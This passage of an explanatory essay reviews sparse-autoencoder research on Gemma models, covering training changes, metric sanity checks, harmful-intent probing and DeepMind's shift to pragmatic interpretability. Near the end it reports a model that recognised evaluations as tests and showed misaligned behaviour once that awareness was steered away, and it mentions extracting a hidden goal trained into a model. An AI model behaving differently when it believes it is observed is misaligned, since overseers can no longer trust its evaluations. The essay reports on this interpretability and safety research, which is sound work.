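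where p_i is the frequency of latent i and p₀ is a chosen scale. With p₀ at 10%, the fifty rare latents cost 0.55λ and the single frequent one costs 3λ. In tests on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated high-frequency latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. Smith and colleagues weren't sure it was an improvement. Some of those latents might be meaningful in ways nobody has worked out, or the penalty might just break each one into several rarer latents that are equally hard to read. For Gemma Scope 2 the team combined a strong version of the frequency penalty with the quadratic L0 penalty, and no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens.

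Matryoshka training is the answer to absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the first m of them to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, for several values of m at once:

L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The number of active latents is limited separately. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the early latents and "short" comes later. On the word "short", the early group's squared error is 2 if the "starts with S" latent is off and 1 if it is on. Leaving it off now adds 1 to the error, which is more than the saving in sparsity as long as λ is below 1. With the early latent on, the later one only has to represent what is specific to "short".

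On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured much less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, with a small loss in reconstruction. In its announcement, Google DeepMind says the technique resolves certain flaws in the first suite. This is probably a little too strong, because latents in a Matryoshka SAE can still be redundant or mix several concepts, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The evaluation by McDougall and colleagues doesn't measure absorption in the new suite.

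The last change in Gemma Scope 2 was to fine-tune the base-model SAEs for use on the chat models. The team took user prompts from two public datasets, had the Gemma 3 chat models answer them, and fine-tuned the SAEs on the resulting activations. Smith and colleagues had found that fine-tuning existing SAEs on real chat replies worked about as well as training new ones from scratch on the same replies.

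### Do good scores mean real latents?

McDougall and colleagues repeat the first paper's warning that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. In the ICML paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the usual measures in two ways.

They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained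 about 67% of the variance. The features could therefore be recovered, at least in the easier case, but explained variance did not reveal that most SAEs had missed them. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and correlated features, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

The second test used real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained SAEs with one part fixed at random values, either the decoder's directions or the encoder's. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

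| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, because they report only the best baseline for each measure in their headline figures. Across all their comparisons, the trained SAEs were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 cases and at editing in 20 of 30.

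The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature, and its encoder can learn freely too. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) confirms that the choice of baseline matters. It tested SAEs by switching latents off and measuring the effect. A trained SAE scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one. The second figure depended on how strictly the baseline was frozen.

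The frozen encoder's result is harder to dismiss. Its latents respond to random directions, yet the best one for a given concept detected it with an accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With over 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by luck. A score of 0.72 is much less impressive against this baseline than against guessing. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the measures, not as a verdict on SAEs.

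### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

An SAE whose latents are easy to interpret may still not be very useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, 2026) tested this for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to push the model towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They used a judge model to rate whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

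The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is also the better one for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and had disappeared by an L0 of 520. Wang and colleagues then chose, from each SAE, the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions. This improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation fell to about zero. Interpretability scores are therefore a poor guide to which SAE to steer with, but researchers who want to understand a model still need interpretable latents.

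### What researchers have done with the suites

The DeepMind team discovered almost by accident that Gemma Scope can help find flaws in datasets. When Smith and colleagues compared a dataset of harmful requests with one of harmless requests, a latent that seemed to detect question marks was among the best at telling them apart, because only the harmless set contained questions. A classifier trained on this data could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. The team doubted that it would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone, but acknowledged that other researchers had found similar flaws by looking at the texts on which a probe scores highest.

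Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. He trained copies of the Gemma 3 1B chat model on four separate tasks. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, which suggests little had changed. The SAE's latent values differed far more, with a similarity as low as 0.557 at layer 22 after training on a reasoning task. Some of that gap may come from the SAE itself, because a tiny change in a latent's score can move it across the JumpReLU threshold and switch the latent on or off.

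Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers, but his evidence is mixed. At layer 7, three directions of change switched unusually many latents after safety training, compared with one after each of the other tasks. However, the similarity of the latent values fell further at layer 22 (to 0.707) than at layer 7 (to 0.898), almost exactly as it did after training on mathematics.

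## Why did the team deprioritise SAE research, and was it right?

The team had no ground truth to check latents against, so it couldn't judge from the usual scores whether SAEs were worth the effort. Smith and colleagues therefore looked for a task that people outside interpretability would care about and that already had a good method to beat. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with a task as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already be competitive at an easier one.

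### The probing experiment

The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt from the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The method to beat was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the activation:

score(x) = w·x + b

An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but its only inputs are the values of k chosen latents. The team expected the linear probe to do well on familiar data because it has far more inputs. Those extra inputs also let it pick up accidental cues in the training set. The team thought a probe on a few meaningful latents would pick up fewer of these cues and so do better on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data of a different kind from the training data.

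The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. It made others harmless by changing the task, for example to counting the words in the original request. It still labelled a prompt with a jailbreak "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked.

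This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples. The OOD set drew on other datasets and used two jailbreaks and two harmless rewrites that were not in the training set. When a jailbreak came in several strengths, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the OOD test harder.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set.

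Single latents did clearly worse and couldn't fit the training set. With between five and twenty latents, SAE probes were nearly perfect on in-distribution data, but their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the out-of-distribution set, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Fine-tuning the SAEs on real chat replies closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

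Using only a few latents wasn't the whole problem. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, which draws on every latent at once:

w·x̂ = Σ_i (w·d_i) f_i(x) + w·b_dec

Here d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. If such a probe does worse than one trained on the true activation, the SAE's error, x − x̂, must contain useful information. The loss in AUROC was at most 0.0024 on familiar data. On the OOD set, it was 0.048 for the original SAEs and 0.039 for fine-tuned ones. A loss of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe misorders about one pair of prompts in twenty, instead of one in a thousand.

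The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing accidental cues such as the question marks in the harmless set. The team removed several such formatting differences before training the final probes. That presumably helped the linear probe on the OOD set too, so the comparison understates what the SAEs contributed. Because the flaws are in the data, a researcher could also use Gemma Scope to clean a dataset before training a probe on another model that has no SAEs.

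Smith and colleagues couldn't say why the SAE probes fell short. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. The accidental cues may also have had latents just as clean as the real signal's, in which case making the probe sparse wouldn't favour the real signal. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once.

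### Results on other tasks

One task could be a bad fit for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes on 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs and compared them with five standard methods on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

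For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this first with only the standard methods and then with SAE probes added, so the difference in test scores measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

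SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain when data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled, although SAEs had seemed more likely to help in those conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and corrupted up to half of the labels. On eight datasets with OOD tests, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this.

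Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. Anthropic's researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole prompt, the share fell to 8.7%.

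The study used layer 20 throughout because the standard methods did best there, and this choice may favour the baselines. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), pointed out that some concepts may have clean latents only at other layers. A linear probe can make up for this by combining many weak signals, but a probe on a few latents can't.

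The most awkward result for the team's own programme came from a comparison of eight SAE designs, including Gated and JumpReLU, on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

SAEs had also disappointed in unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons by fixing the values of related latents, but Kantamneni and colleagues report that this worked less well than existing methods. Smith and colleagues also cite negative results on steering from Wu and colleagues, though later work by Wang and colleagues suggests that these results may depend partly on which latents are used.

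Smith and colleagues describe the probing and unlearning studies as "parallel external work", but the studies weren't fully independent of the team. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored the probing study, and Conmy co-authored the unlearning study. I doubt that their involvement biased the results against SAEs, given how much these researchers had invested in SAEs.

### What the team gave up

In March 2025 the team deprioritised research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves, at least temporarily. It kept SAEs as a tool, and said that they were not useless and that others should not all stop working on them. But it no longer expected SAEs, or relatives such as transcoders, to transform interpretability any time soon, and it speculated that the field had put too much effort into them.

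The team turned to comparing models before and after fine-tuning, studying models that researchers had trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It said it might return to SAEs if it found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made real progress on their main flaws. It recommended that researchers who continued with SAEs work on specific flaws, such as absorption, which Matryoshka SAEs had addressed, or on reducing the compute needed for training. It advised putting much less work into improving the reconstruction of activations at a given sparsity.

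That last piece of advice has the best support. The team had spent much of 2024 on this trade-off, and neither SAEBench nor the comparison of eight designs found that improvements in it reliably carried over to other tasks. The release of Gemma Scope 2 nine months later did not reverse the decision to deprioritise SAE research, since a team can supply a tool without making its improvement a research priority.

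### Was it a fair test of SAEs?

Marks, who works at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong conclusion from its probing experiment. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts. If they don't, that would be a limitation of interpretability in general, and he had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

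Suppose an SAE has perfect latents for weapons, hacking and fraud, but the harmful training prompts are only about weapons and hacking. A probe on those two latents would classify the training set perfectly but miss every prompt about fraud, although nothing is wrong with the SAE. A linear probe might catch some of the fraud prompts if the model's directions for the three topics overlap. Smith and colleagues partly accept this point in their post, saying they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform linear probes on out-of-distribution data.

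Nanda replied that he had changed his mind for several reasons besides this experiment. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had turned out to have many flaws, and their few successes seemed niche or contrived. He would have been content if SAE probes had come a close second. A large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because they were bad SAEs or because the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

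Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and unclear latents count against SAEs in particular. But he argued that someone who uses a linear probe only as a classifier learns nothing about how the model works, so if the probe outperforms SAEs, that mostly shows the task didn't need interpretability. Conmy agreed with most of this and said he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general. He still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

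I think Marks is right about the probes on a few latents, but his argument doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activation exactly, so a linear probe would perform as well on its output as on the original. With the real SAEs, the probe scores about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the out-of-distribution set, and that drop is a defect of these SAEs regardless of how well sparse probing should work.

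Marks also suggested a test he would consider fair, in which people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of what the latents represent. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three OOD tasks, using a language model to rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. Both gains were much smaller than the probes' losses in moving to OOD data.

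### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

One commenter on the March post called the test of detecting harmful intent unfair because it uses a concept that people have already defined, which an SAE doesn't need. The model might represent harm slightly differently from the benchmark, and an SAE that captured that representation faithfully would then score worse. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

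Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have a mixed record because their usefulness depends on the task. SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts, they say, but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Nanda came to nearly the same conclusion in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He called SAEs "pretty great" for coming up with hypotheses about a model, but said they work less well than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know roughly which concept they want.

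Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published at about the same time as the talk, lists two good examples of discovery with SAEs. SAEs revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing, and helped researchers extract a hidden goal that others had trained into a model.

But discovery methods also need to be compared with baselines. According to Marks, plain semantic search of the training data also worked well in the hidden-goal exercise. Google DeepMind notes that the data contained some obviously suspicious documents, which may not be true in a real case.

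Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to detect bad grammar and often disagreed with the labels. The researchers treated the majority vote of three language models as correct, and by that measure 25% of the labels were wrong. They later found that logistic regression also revealed this kind of error, although the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

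Kantamneni and Engels still found such flaws much easier to spot with SAEs, partly because the tools for browsing latents already existed. They also doubted that their baseline would work if the accidental cue was only the second or third most important one. An SAE lists many separate candidates, whereas a linear probe combines everything into one direction, which gives SAEs an advantage for exploration that none of the probing comparisons measured.

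### Pragmatic interpretability

By the end of 2025, the team had given up both SAE research and the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would choose problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. It would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning.

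Google DeepMind presents its own SAE research as a cautionary example. The team writes that it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress through sparsity and reconstruction, and that it would have learned much faster from proxy tasks. It cites one exception to the poor results on known concepts, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs outperformed other classifiers for personal information but did worse than them on English-only data.

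The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested real use, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, although the team says that in 2024 it would have expected them to make such steering easier.

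In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues against giving up on full understanding. He says that researchers who don't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working, and that AGI will probably look very different from current models. He also argues that ambitious research does get feedback. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and measure how much its performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement.

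A commenter replied that humans probably can't fully understand an AI system, because it absorbs so much of the world's detail. To be certain of even one answer about the system, the commenter argued, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter saw little reason to call the research "ambitious" rather than "pragmatic" if it aims only for more reliable answers, but still wanted it to continue because it may carry over better to very different systems.

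Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. It argues only that too many researchers already do. Gao's main example of progress is a method that trains new models from scratch to be easier to interpret, with circuits that a person can often understand in a day. His argument therefore isn't really a case for returning to SAEs.
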